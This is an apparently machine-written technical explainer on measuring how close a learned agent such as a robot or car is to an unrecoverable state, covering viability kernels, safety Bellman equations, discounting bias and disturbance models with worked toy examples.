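# Measuring how close a learned agent is to a state it cannot recover from

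## What it means for an agent to be beyond recovery

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Examples include a walking robot, a self-driving car and a language model that runs commands on a computer. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and a learned agent gets its policy from data or from trial and error. The state is everything about the agent and its surroundings at one moment that affects what can happen next, so a car's state includes its speed as well as its position. The failure set is the set of states that count as failure, such as a collision, a fall or an emptied bank account. Someone has to define this set beforehand, which is fairly easy for a car and much harder for open-ended work.

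An agent can be beyond recovery before it reaches the failure set. For example, a car may be undamaged and on the road but going too fast to stop before it hits an obstacle. The recoverability margin is the amount of disturbance, time or error left before the agent can no longer recover. Engineers who can estimate it can let the agent continue while the margin is large and intervene while that can still prevent failure.

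Several fields have their own version of this idea. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) traces the mathematical theory to 1976 and to an attempt to turn the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* into equations, with chance as the many ways a system may evolve and necessity as the limits it must stay within. In robotics, *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) studies states from which a robot will collide whatever path it takes. In ecology, *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) defines precariousness as how close a system currently is to a threshold.

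### Failed, doomed and viable states

An engineer who knows exactly how the world responds to every action can sort states into three classes. The first is the failure set. The second contains the unrecoverable states, which are outside the failure set but from which every sequence of actions eventually leads into it. The remaining states make up the viability kernel, where at least one sequence of actions from each state avoids failure indefinitely.

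*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr et al., 2019) illustrates the classes with a toy spaceship that hovers above the ground, where gravity gets stronger closer to the surface. The ship has five possible states and can fire its thrusters at two levels or fall. State 5 is the crash. In state 4 the ship is still in the air but will eventually crash whatever it does. States 1, 2 and 3 form the viability kernel, though in state 3 only one action avoids an eventual crash. The paper bases its safety measure on the number of actions in a given state that keep the ship inside the kernel.

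To avoid failure, an agent must stay in the viability kernel, the set of states from which it can keep avoiding failure indefinitely. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) explains why it is not enough to forbid actions that lead directly to failure. An agent can obey that rule at every step and still reach a state from which it will soon have no action that satisfies the rule. Finding the kernel therefore requires calculating what can happen after the next step.

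An agent may visibly fail soon after it becomes unable to recover, or much later. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) illustrates the short delay with a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. He illustrates the longer one with a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. The plane may fly on for some time, but if no route through the cave avoids a crash, every state inside it is unrecoverable. So are the states outside the cave from which the plane can no longer avoid entering it.

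The definitions from robotics and viability theory are almost equivalent. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, calls a state an inevitable collision state if every possible sequence of controls leads to a collision at some time. From any other state, some sequence of controls avoids collision at all times, which is what it means for a state to belong to the viability kernel when collisions are the failure set.

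*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines the kernel for a random world as the states from which the agent can avoid failure almost surely (with probability one). This test is so strict that even a small risk can leave the kernel empty. If each step carries a 0.1% risk of a fall that no policy can remove, the probability of lasting 1,000 steps is about 37%, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as the number of steps grows, so no state qualifies. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found a related problem with robots among people, where so many states counted as inevitable collisions that a robot would have to stop and wait far too often. They replaced the yes-or-no label with an estimated collision probability for each state.

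### Two meanings of "unrecoverable"

Suppose someone walks into a safe room and the door locks behind them. Their situation is unrecoverable in one common sense, because they cannot restore an earlier condition, but not in the sense used above, because they can still avoid failure. Similarly, state 3 of the toy spaceship belongs to the viability kernel, but the ship can never return from it to states 1 and 2. LaValle makes the same point with a car that cannot reverse out of a dead-end alley but can avoid failure by stopping and staying there.

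A step that can be undone can still put an agent in an unrecoverable state. If deleting a customer's file counts as failure, an agent that deletes one has failed, even if an administrator restores the file from a backup a minute later. It helps to reserve "unrecoverable" for states from which failure is unavoidable and "irreversible" for steps that cannot be undone.

Irreversibility matters most for agents that learn without resets. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) built simulated tasks where they could adjust how easily a mistake becomes permanent, whether an object falls off a table, a motor burns out, or loose grains scatter beyond retrieval. In one task, a robot arm repositions objects on a table. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended in a permanent trap rose from 0.10 to 0.95 for learners without resets. When Shaik and Venkataraman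 added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended trapped. This comparison convincingly separates irreversibility from difficulty.

The benchmark labels a state irreversible when a search in the simulator finds no way back to the starting conditions. Shaik and Venkataraman describe this as a lower bound on irreversibility, but a search can fail even when a way back exists. Unless the search is exhaustive, the benchmark could label too many states irreversible.

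Reversibility is also a matter of degree. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, a 2026 paper on automated planning, distinguishes actions that an agent might be able to undo from actions that it can undo whatever their outcome. *Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates the probability that the agent returns to its earlier state. After each action, the algorithm waits a fixed number of steps, records whether the agent has returned, and updates a running average. This takes little computation, but it doesn't measure whether an agent that stayed away could have returned. If an agent walks through an unlocked door and has no reason to go back, that action will score near zero even though the agent could have undone it.

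Anyone comparing published figures should check how each paper defines "failure." *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a work on robotic manipulation, counts a state as a valid failure only if some policy can still complete the task from it. A dropped cup within reach is a failure by this definition. In viability theory, the same state need not be a failure and could lie well inside the viability kernel.

### The best possible policy and the agent's own

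The viability kernel depends on what some policy could do, but the agent's actual policy may do much worse. Massiani and colleagues call a state viable if some controller can avoid failure from it, but they call a particular controller safe for that state only if its own path avoids failure. A margin can therefore measure the distance to the point where no controller could avoid failure, or the distance to the point where this agent, left to itself, will fail. For any fixed agent, the second distance is never larger than the first.

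Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, show that one policy can fail to recover from states that another policy could recover from. In their simplest example, a car moves at constant forward speed along a highway with an on-ramp and a construction zone. Its policy steers back to the centre of the lane only when the car is already near the centre, and steers further away everywhere else. This policy keeps the car safe only from a region near the centreline, although other policies could keep it safe from a larger area.

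Guan and Li then look for states outside that region from which different steering could return the car to it safely within finite time. They leave the original policy alone inside its safe region and correct it only where such a return is possible. In simulated urban driving, this cut safety incidents by 48%, which suggests that other actions could have avoided roughly half of the original policy's incidents. Their notion of recovery is narrower than viability, because a car that could stay safe forever by other means, but could never return to the region where its original policy is safe, does not count as recoverable.

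Control engineers use a related term, the region of attraction, for the states from which a particular policy returns to its intended behaviour. Many systems also have a separate recovery policy, used only to bring the system back from danger, and the margin then depends on how good that policy is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) therefore defines a state as recoverable if a specified backup policy can return the system to a known safe set within N steps, with high probability. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tested recovery policies from states into which a trained policy had driven the robot. They succeeded 97 to 100% of the time on two simulated robots, but only 70 to 91% on a third, the four-legged Ant. These figures come from one representative run per robot, so the exact ranges mean little, but a monitor that treated all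 three recovery policies as reliable would overstate the margin on Ant.

### When conditions differ from training

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent was trained in and those it is used in. The agent may meet objects, scenes or instructions unlike those it learned from, its sensors may produce different readings of the same scene, or the same action in the same state may have a different result. Real changes often mix these. *SAFECAST* (2026), which concerns robots that act on camera images and verbal instructions, lists visual shifts, language shifts, combinations of the two, and the move from simulation to a real robot. That move can change both the camera image and the physics.

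A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 40 m away. The distance it needs to stop is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its braking deceleration. On a dry road the car can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 400/16 = 25 m and has a margin of 15 m. On a wet road it can brake at only 4 m/s², so it needs 400/8 = 50 m and its margin is −10 m. On the wet road, braking can no longer prevent a collision, even though the car has not yet hit the wall.

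A monitor that assumes a dry road still reports 15 m. It is wrong by 25 m and, worse, wrong about the sign. Its speed reading is correct, its distance reading is correct, and both are perfectly familiar from training, so an alarm for unusual inputs would stay silent as well. The only thing that has changed is the number 8, which the monitor never observes until the car brakes. (Any deceleration above 5 m/s² would have been enough to stop from this position, so the estimate could have tolerated some loss of grip, just not this much.)

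Suppose the road stays dry but the range sensor reads a fifth too long. At a true distance of 22 m, the car is already 3 m past the last point where it could stop, but the sensor reads 26.4 m and the monitor reports a margin of plus 1.4 m. Suppose instead that the sensor is accurate but the wall has a mirrored surface that the car's vision system recognises only from 20 m. At the 40 m mark, a driver who knew about the wall would have 15 m to spare, but the car's own policy brakes too late.

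In both of these cases, the physical boundary of the unrecoverable states has stayed where it was, but either the estimate of the margin has become inaccurate or the agent's policy has become worse relative to the best possible one. Rain moves the boundary itself. Walker and colleagues describe the same thing in ecosystems, where a threshold can move past the system instead of the system crossing it. For example, phosphorus from farming may build up in the soil around a clear lake and make the lake precarious before the water looks any different.

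### Five choices behind every margin

The 15 m figure depends on five choices as well as on the car: the failure set, the disturbances allowed, who recovers and by what means, the time horizon, and the unit.

Whether an agent is beyond recovery depends on the failure set, the states that count as failures. On the wet road, the car would hit the wall at about 9 m/s even under full braking. It is beyond recovery if any impact counts as a failure, but recoverable if only impacts above 10 m/s count.

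The 15 m margin also depends on the wall staying still. Fraichard calculates the distance needed as (v + w)²/2a when the obstacle approaches at speed w and the vehicle must brake and then reverse until it matches that speed. If the obstacle were a truck approaching at 5 m/s on the dry road, the car would need 39 m of the 40 m available, which reduces the margin to about 1 m.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on who or what performs the recovery. A policy that takes one second to react covers 20 m before it starts to brake, so its margin on the dry road is minus 5 m, compared with plus 15 m for the best possible policy. If the obstacle is narrow, the car may be able to swerve and so recover from a state where braking alone would fail. Sometimes the recovery comes from outside the agent. Fraichard examined museum tour-guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had operated in crowds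 without noticeable collision problems, although none of their methods guaranteed safety among moving objects. He conjectures, in what he admits is a provocative claim, that the people around the machines avoided them.

The time horizon is easy to overlook. On the wet road, the impact comes about 2.8 seconds after the car starts to brake, so a planner that looks only two seconds ahead finds no collision and treats the state as acceptable. Fraichard therefore requires reasoning over an infinite horizon in general, but allows that the time needed to stop is enough in a static environment. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* concedes that safety cannot generally be ensured forever when obstacles move, and achieves this only in two special cases.

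The last choice is the unit. The same car, 40 m from the wall on a dry road, has all of these margins:

| Unit | Meaning in this example | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | ground left before the car must brake fully | 15 m |
| Time | how long it can continue at 20 m/s before it must brake fully | 0.75 s |
| Number of wrong actions | decisions not to brake, at one decision every 0.1 s | 7 |
| Size of push | sudden extra speed from which it could still stop | about 5.3 m/s |
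| Probability | chance that braking can still prevent a crash, if the road has a one-in-ten chance of being wet | 90% |

Distance and time margins are not interchangeable. A second car that travels at 5 m/s, about 16.6 m from the wall, also has a distance margin of 15 m, but its time margin is three seconds, four times as long. A small margin also doesn't always mean great danger. Walker and colleagues point out that the best temperature for the human body is very close to the one that kills, and that people survive because their bodies strongly resist being moved away from the best temperature.

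## Theory: computing which states can still be recovered

An engineer who can list every state, and who knows which state follows from each action, can find the viability kernel with a short procedure:

1. List every state outside the failure set.
2. Cross off each state from which no action leads to a state still on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round crosses nothing off.

The states left at the end are the viability kernel. Each has an action that leads to a state still on the list, so the agent can keep choosing such actions forever. From a state removed in round n, the agent fails within n steps whatever it does. On a finite list the procedure always finishes, because every round except the last makes the list shorter.

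### A spaceship with five states

The toy spaceship of Heim and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. The table below uses a similar ship with simpler arithmetic. Gravity pulls the ship down one level in state 1, two in state 2, three in state 3 and four in state 4. Low thrust lifts it two levels and full thrust three. The ship cannot rise above state 1, and it crashes if it drops to state 5 or below.

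| State | Fall | Low thrust | Full thrust | Actions that stay in the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | crash | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | crash | crash | crash | 0 |

The list starts with states 1 to 4. Round one removes state 4, because all three actions there lead to a crash. In round two, full thrust still holds the ship in state 3, and from states 1 and 2 several actions keep it within the list. Round two therefore removes nothing, and the kernel is states 1, 2 and 3, as in the original.

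If the full-thrust setting breaks, state 4 still leaves the list in round one. State 3 now leaves in round two, because its remaining actions lead to a crash or to state 4. The ship can still hover in state 2 on low thrust, so the kernel shrinks to states 1 and 2. A ship hovering in state 3 when the setting breaks becomes unrecoverable even though it hasn't moved.

*Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel* (2018) applies the same brute-force approach to a simulated hopping robot. The robot's state is its height at the top of each hop, and its action is the angle of the leg. The kernel ends at a normalised height of 0.675. Below that, every available action leads to a lower hop until the robot falls.

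### Counting the actions that keep the agent safe

The last column of the table is Heim and colleagues' safety measure, Λ(s). It counts the viable actions in a state, which are those that keep the agent in the kernel. With continuous actions, it measures the size of the set of viable actions instead. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) had already extended viability from states to state-action pairs, which lets an engineer examine a robot's tolerance for wrong actions before designing a controller.

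Agents can learn this measure by trial and error. In the method of Heim and colleagues, the agent records a zero for an action that causes a failure. For any other action, it records the current estimate for the state that followed. Zeros therefore spread backwards from the crash, much as they do in the crossing-off procedure. On a continuous version of the spaceship, the estimate had nearly converged after 250 trials, of which 8% failed. The agent therefore had to crash about 20 times to find the boundary, which is acceptable for a simulated ship but may not be for a real one.

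Heim and colleagues also define safe levels, such as all states with more than two viable actions, and conclude that an agent in such a level can stay there indefinitely. This is true for a level of zero, which is the viability kernel, but not generally for higher levels. For example, a state may have three viable actions that all lead to state 3 of the spaceship, which has only one. An agent that starts in the first state cannot keep more than one viable action available. An engineer who wants to guarantee a minimum number of viable actions can treat every state below that minimum as a failure and run the crossing-off procedure again.

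The count also depends on how the designer divides the actions. If the ship had two nearly identical full-thrust settings, the count in state 3 would double without making the ship any safer. The count is still useful for agents that sometimes act at random. *Viability of Future Actions* uses the fact that a safe policy can choose only among viable actions, so its entropy (a measure of how random the choices are) in a state cannot exceed the logarithm of the count. In the table, this limit is 1.10 in state 1, 0.69 in state 2 and zero in state 3. A policy that earns a bonus for entropy therefore tends to avoid states like 3. In the paper's experiments, larger bonuses kept agents further from the failure set and made them more robust to noise in their actions, but the agents also took longer to reach their targets.

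### The safety value function

The safety value function turns the kernel's yes or no into a graded number. An engineer first chooses a margin function l(s), which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. The safety value V(s) is the lowest margin on the path ahead, if the agent follows the policy that keeps this lowest point as high as possible:

V(s) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of l(sₜ), where s₀ = s.

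For the spaceship, let l be 4, 3, 2 and 1 in states 1 to 4, and −1 after a crash. In states 1, 2 and 3 the ship can hover or climb, so its margin need never fall below the present value, and V is 4, 3 and 2. In state 4, l is still 1, but the crash is unavoidable, so V is −1. The sign of V therefore shows whether a state is in the kernel, while l turns negative only once the ship enters the failure set.

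To compute V without checking every possible path, split the path into the present moment and everything afterwards. The agent cannot change the present margin. The best it can achieve afterwards is the highest value of V among the states it can reach next. The lowest point of the whole path is the smaller of these two numbers:

V(s) = min{ l(s), maxₐ V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows action a. This is the safety Bellman equation. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. The more familiar version in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) adds up rewards over time. Here the minimum replaces the sum, because a large margin tomorrow cannot compensate for a crash today.

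Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the same calculation in continuous time. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, survey the field. If the state changes at rate f(s, a, d) under action a and disturbance d, and the calculation ends at a fixed time, the value satisfies

0 = min{ l(s) − V(s,t), ∂V/∂t + maxₐ min_d ∇V · f(s,a,d) }.

One of the two terms must be zero and the other cannot be negative. When the first is zero, the margin is at its lowest now. When the second is zero, the lowest point comes later, and V stays constant along the best path towards it. Solvers usually divide the state space into a grid and work backwards from the final time.

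The discrete equation can have more than one solution, which is a problem for learning. In the spaceship example, full thrust keeps the ship in state 3, so the equation there is V(3) = min{2, max(V(3), −1)}. The correct answer is 2, but 1.5, 0 and −0.5 also satisfy the equation. A calculation that starts from V = l and works downwards finds the correct answer. A neural network that starts from random numbers may settle on a wrong one, and the equation can't be used to correct it.

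### Why discounting makes the estimate too optimistic

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted form that removes the wrong answers:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), maxₐ V(s′) }.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and acts as the probability that the episode continues for another step. Updating two guesses for V once with this equation shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. This makes the update a contraction, so repeating it leads to the same answer from any starting guess. For state 3, the only solution is now V(3) = 2.

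The discounted value can be positive even when failure is unavoidable. Suppose the current margin is 1, the best next state has a value of −0.05, and γ is 0.9. The true value of the current state is −0.05, because failure is unavoidable. The discounted equation gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.05) = +0.055, so a safety filter that relies on the sign would let the agent continue.

The error always goes in this direction. The discounted update averages l(s) with min{l(s), maxₐ V(s′)}, and l(s) is never smaller than that minimum. The undiscounted update leaves the true value function unchanged, so the discounted update, applied to the same function, returns values at least as high as the true ones. Raising the value of later states cannot lower the value of earlier ones, so further updates keep the result at or above the true values. Discounting can therefore make an unsafe state look safe, but not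 the reverse.

The discount factor γ determines how long before an unavoidable crash the discounted value turns negative. If an agent will crash in exactly k steps whatever it does, and its margin is 1 until the crash and −1 after it, its true value is −1 but its discounted value is 1 − 2γᵏ. At γ = 0.9, the discounted value is positive for every state seven or more steps from the crash. At γ = 0.99, it is positive from 69 steps. With ten decisions per second, the discounted value therefore shows that the state is unrecoverable only in the last 0.6 seconds at γ = 0.9, and in the last 6.8 seconds at γ = 0.99.

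The formula also shows that, with margins of plus and minus 1, the discounted value can be converted into an estimate of the time to failure. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar relation. It trains a safety filter with a reward of 1 for each step that stays safe and within the region where the learned world model is reliable, and a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) for failing or leaving that region. From the resulting value Q, it derives a lower bound on the expected number of steps before either happens, log_γ((1 − (1 − γ)Q)/2). At γ = 0.99 and Q = 0, the bound is about 69 steps. A number of steps has a clear meaning even when the sign of the discounted value is wrong.

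One remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, argue that this makes training less stable as the estimates become more accurate, because the contraction weakens as γ approaches 1. Their method instead records the worst margin over a random number of steps, 100 on average at their main setting. It then includes the current estimate for the last state reached only some of the time, and less often after longer stretches. They report more accurate boundaries and margins than the one-step method on simulated and real humanoid robots. Their method also errs towards optimism at any finite setting, because ignoring the end of a path can only hide failures. It estimates the value of the robot's existing policy, not of the best possible one.

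Discounting can also preserve the sign. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply the margin at each later moment by a positive factor that shrinks with time, which cannot make a negative margin positive. The corresponding step-by-step equation for avoiding failure is V(s) = min{ l(s), γ maxₐ V(s′) }. It gives −0.045 in the example above, so the doomed state keeps its negative sign. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their operator is a contraction and that its solution matches the Hamilton-Jacobi one.

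But over an infinite horizon, this removes the margin inside the kernel. In state 3 of the spaceship, the equation becomes V(3) = min{2, 0.9 V(3)}, whose only solution is zero. The same happens in states 1 and 2. Every recoverable state has a value of zero, and every doomed state has a negative value. A finite horizon keeps the values of recoverable states positive, but they shrink as the horizon grows.

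Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar result with a different method. They use a running cost that is zero outside a target set and negative inside it. The costs are summed over time, so the method fits standard reinforcement learning. When the target is the failure set and the agent tries to avoid it, the total is negative if failure is unavoidable and zero otherwise. They criticise earlier discounted methods because the learned values do not accurately represent the true safe sets. One such method, from *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, matches the true set only as the discounting disappears.

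An engineer therefore has to choose between the form introduced by Fisac and colleagues, which keeps a graded margin but puts the boundary in the wrong place, and the sign-preserving forms, which put the boundary in the right place but cannot distinguish a safe state with a wide margin from one with a narrow margin. The exact boundary is also easy to misplace when a neural network approximates it. At γ = 0.9, a state 100 steps from an unavoidable crash has a value of about −0.00003, so a tiny approximation error would be enough to make it look recoverable.

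### The sign has a fixed meaning, but the size does not

The size of a safety value depends on the choice of margin function l, so a value of 2 does not necessarily mean twice as safe as a value of 1. Suppose l is replaced with φ(l), where φ is any continuous, increasing function with φ(0) = 0, such as the cube. The new margin function is positive and negative in the same states as l. Because φ preserves order, applying it before or after the minimums and maximums in the definition of V gives the same result, so the new safety value is φ(V). This has the same sign as V everywhere, so the boundary does not move, but the measured distance from it generally changes.

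Cubing the spaceship's values of 4, 3, 2 and −1 gives 64, 27, 8 and −1. State 1's margin was twice state 3's and is now eight times as large. If the safety filter takes over whenever the value falls below 3.5, it intervenes in states 2 and 3 on the old scale but in neither on the new one.

Choosing a different margin function can change even the ranking of states. Suppose l is 1 in state 1 and 3 in state 2, perhaps because the air is thin at the top. The boundary is still between states 3 and 4, but state 2 now has a higher safety value than state 1. Published margins from two systems are comparable only if both use the same margin function in the same units.

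Discounting makes this worse because rescaling can then also move the boundary. In the earlier example, the doomed state had a present margin of 1, a next value of −0.05 and a discounted value of +0.055. If we divide all positive margins by ten and leave the negative ones unchanged, the discounted value becomes 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.05) = −0.035, and the state correctly counts as doomed. With the usual discounted equation, small positive margins and large negative ones make the estimate more cautious, so a seemingly harmless choice of units can determine when a safety filter intervenes.

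### Worst-case and random disturbances

Now suppose a gust can push the spaceship down by up to one level at each step. An engineer who wants a guarantee must assume that the gust comes whenever it does the most harm. In the crossing-off procedure, an action now counts as safe only if the ship's next state is still on the list whatever the gust. In the Bellman equation, the agent maximises over actions and an imaginary opponent minimises over disturbances, as in the Hamilton-Jacobi formula above.

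| Largest gust, in levels per step | Viability kernel |
|---|---|
| 0 | states 1, 2 and 3 |
| 1 | states 1 and 2 |
| 2 | state 1 |
| 3 | none |

This table gives a more meaningful margin than V does. State 3 tolerates no gusts, state 2 tolerates repeated gusts of one level, and state 1 tolerates repeated gusts of two levels. These margins have a physical unit and don't change when l is rescaled, but each gust strength requires a separate calculation.

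The worst-case approach can also make an agent far too cautious, because real disturbances are often random, as Ganai and colleagues point out. With a limit of three levels, no state of the spaceship counts as recoverable, even if a gust that strong comes only once in a century.

The alternative is to require a high probability of survival over a limited time. Eisele and colleagues define a state as viable if some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. They limit the time because the noise in their model is unbounded, which rules out statements about an infinite future. Suppose a one-level gust has a 1% chance of hitting the spaceship at each step. A ship hovering in state 3 has a 96% chance of surviving five steps and a 91% chance of surviving ten. If the required probability is 95%, state 3 is viable over five steps but unrecoverable over ten.

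Another probabilistic measure is the average time until a robot falls. *Viability in State-Action Space*, Heim's thesis (2019), discusses earlier work that computed this for simple walking models. The average time accounts for any source of uncertainty, but the engineer has to recompute it from scratch whenever the distribution of disturbances changes. A worst-case kernel stays valid for any disturbance within its limit, however often it occurs. This is a strong argument for the worst-case version when an agent moves to a new environment, provided that the limit still holds there.

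*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) combines both approaches. The method learns from flight data how large the disturbances are likely to be, then computes a worst-case safe set for that range. It overrides the learning policy when the safety calculation requires it or when new observations reduce confidence in the calculation. In the experiment, a quadrotor learned to fly without crashing and retreated safely from a strong disturbance introduced during flight. The safety analysis treated the quadrotor as a simple moving point, and overriding the policy when confidence drops gives the system a way to respond when that model is wrong.

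### What one particular policy can recover from

The calculations above mostly concern the best possible policy. For a fixed policy, control engineers traditionally compute the region of attraction instead.

In a simple example, a balancing robot's tilt doubles at every step, minus a correction of up to 1 degree. Full correction holds a tilt of exactly 1 degree forever, but any larger tilt grows until the robot falls. The viability kernel is therefore every tilt up to 1 degree in either direction. A weaker policy that corrects by 1.5 times the tilt, but never by more than 0.6 degrees, returns the robot to upright only from tilts below 0.6 degrees. From 0.8 degrees, corrections of up to 1 degree could bring the tilt down to 0.6, then 0.2, then zero. Under the weaker policy, the tilt rises to 1.0 and then 1.4, from which no policy can recover.

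Engineers can use a Lyapunov function to establish part of a region of attraction without simulating every path. This is a quantity that is zero at the intended state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step the policy takes. It works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the height always falls, the ball must end up at the bottom. For the timid policy, the square of the tilt is a Lyapunov function for every tilt below 0.6 degrees. Up to 0.4 degrees, the policy halves the tilt at each step. Between 0.4 and 0.6 degrees, the new tilt is twice the old one minus 0.6, which is smaller than the old tilt. At 0.6 degrees the tilt stops shrinking, so the proof no longer applies.

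For more complicated systems, a Lyapunov function usually covers only part of the region of attraction. A state outside that part may still be recoverable, and a different function might prove it. The method therefore errs toward caution, the opposite of the error from discounting. But it requires an intended state or a steady rhythm to return to. Heim prefers viability for legged robots partly because irregular movement has neither, and a robot may never fall even if it never settles into a steady gait.

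A compromise is to ask whether some policy can reach a particular safe target in finite time. For walking robots, engineers compute capture regions, the foot placements from which a robot can come to a standstill within a given number of steps. Heim writes that these are typically easier to compute than viability kernels and usually as large or nearly as large. They lie inside the viability kernel because a robot that can stand still can avoid falling. The compromise leaves out some viable states. At exactly 1 degree, for example, the balancing robot can avoid a fall forever but can never return to upright.

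The strictest requirement is that the agent must always be able to go back. Here, a system is ergodic if every state can be reached from every other state. Heim and colleagues report that Moldovan and Abbeel formalised safety as ergodicity for reinforcement learning in 2012, and pointed out that more cautious exploration can often speed up learning. Suppose the spaceship also had a gentle thrust that lifts it one level. Using it in state 2 would let the ship sink to state 3, from which it could not climb back even with gentle thrust. An explorer that must preserve its way back would not use gentle thrust in state 2, while one that must only avoid a crash could. Requiring a way back suits an agent that still has much to learn about the upper levels. However, it rules out part of the kernel, and it protects the agent only if the states it can return to are themselves safe.

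### Combining safety with a task

An agent usually has to perform a task while avoiding failure, and designers commonly handle both by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent fails. Massiani and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any sufficiently large finite penalty makes every optimal policy for a deterministic system stay inside the viability kernel whenever it starts there, and so never fail.

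A rough calculation shows why a finite penalty is enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so the agent can gain at most 100 by leaving the kernel. If failure follows within 100 steps, discounting leaves at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the penalty. A penalty above about 273 therefore outweighs any possible gain. If failure follows within ten steps, about 111 is enough. The longer the delay between leaving the kernel and failing, the larger the penalty must be.

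This theorem concerns the optimal policy, which training may not find. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems. The exact result also fails for agents that earn a bonus for random choices. *Viability of Future Actions* shows that no finite penalty then reproduces the constrained problem exactly, but a large enough penalty comes arbitrarily close and makes the agent's most likely actions match those of the constrained solution.

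Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two aims without a penalty. They learn one value for the task and another for the safety of the current policy. When γ is close to 1, the joint value of an action is roughly the smaller of its expected task reward and its safety value. An action with an expected task reward of 50 and a safety value of −0.5 therefore has a joint value of −0.5, and the agent avoids it if a better action exists.

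The safety value depends on the policy, and the policy depends on the joint value, so a small change in one can cause a jump in the other. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value much faster than the joint value, so that the safety estimate adjusts as the policy changes. They prove convergence when the states and actions form a finite table. They report near-zero violations in experiments with neural networks, which is weaker than the theorem's guarantee of safety at all times.

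The earlier problems of scale and chance return here. If two actions would earn rewards of 50 and 80 but both have a safety value of 2, their joint values are about the same and the agent cannot tell which is better. Rao and colleagues therefore scale the margin function to match the task rewards, so the size of the margin now influences behaviour throughout the kernel. Their equation also takes the worst case over an opponent's disturbances but the average over random outcomes. An action that leads to a value of +1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −1 in the other has an average of +0.98. A positive value therefore doesn't rule out a crash unless the designer treats all harmful randomness as part of the opponent's move.

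### The cost of a grid and the assumptions behind a guarantee

The crossing-off procedure has to store an entry for every state. A robot arm, car or aircraft has continuous states, so engineers divide each dimension into intervals. With 100 intervals per dimension, two dimensions need 10,000 cells and three need a million. Six dimensions, enough for the position and velocity of a single point in space, need 10¹² cells. At four bytes per cell, one copy of the value function takes up four terabytes, and the procedure must also check the available actions in every cell in each round. Ganai et al. and Solanki et al. both put the practical limit at about six dimensions.

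The humanoid robot used by Chen and colleagues has 37 degrees of freedom. Its joint positions and velocities make up at least 74 dimensions, which would require at least 10¹⁴⁸ grid cells at the same resolution. Special structure can help, for example when a system splits into parts that barely affect one another. Otherwise, researchers replace the grid with a neural network trained on sampled states. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists such methods for systems with up to 112 state dimensions, and others that learn from camera images. The network avoids the need to store a grid, but it may be wrong between the sampled states, so the proofs for the exact equation no longer apply automatically.

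Even an exact calculation guarantees safety only if its assumptions hold, the most important being that the dynamics are known. The spaceship's kernel lost state 3 when a thruster setting broke, but an engineer using the old table would still have called that state safe. A wet road similarly shrinks a car's kernel. El-Hajj and colleagues also assume that the dynamics do not change over time and that small differences in state cause only proportionally small differences in motion. Legged robots violate this last assumption because, as Heim notes, every foot impact changes their motion abruptly.

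The calculation also needs a complete failure set. Some omissions do no harm. Counting state 4 of the spaceship as a failure would leave the kernel unchanged, because the ship cannot avoid failure from there anyway. Other omissions can make a failure state look like the safest one. If state 1 is restricted airspace and entering it counts as a failure, the correct kernel is states 2 and 3. If the engineer forgets to include that rule, the calculation gives state 1 the highest safety value and the most viable actions, so a cautious recovery policy would steer the ship into it.

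Worst-case guarantees also require a limit on the disturbances. With a limit of one level, the spaceship counts as safe in state 2, but two consecutive gusts of two levels would make it crash even under full thrust. Raising the limit protects against stronger gusts but shrinks the kernel, which is empty at three levels. Finally, Ganai and colleagues assume that the agent observes its full state, which it cannot do with a faulty sensor.

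## Tests that disturb an agent until it fails

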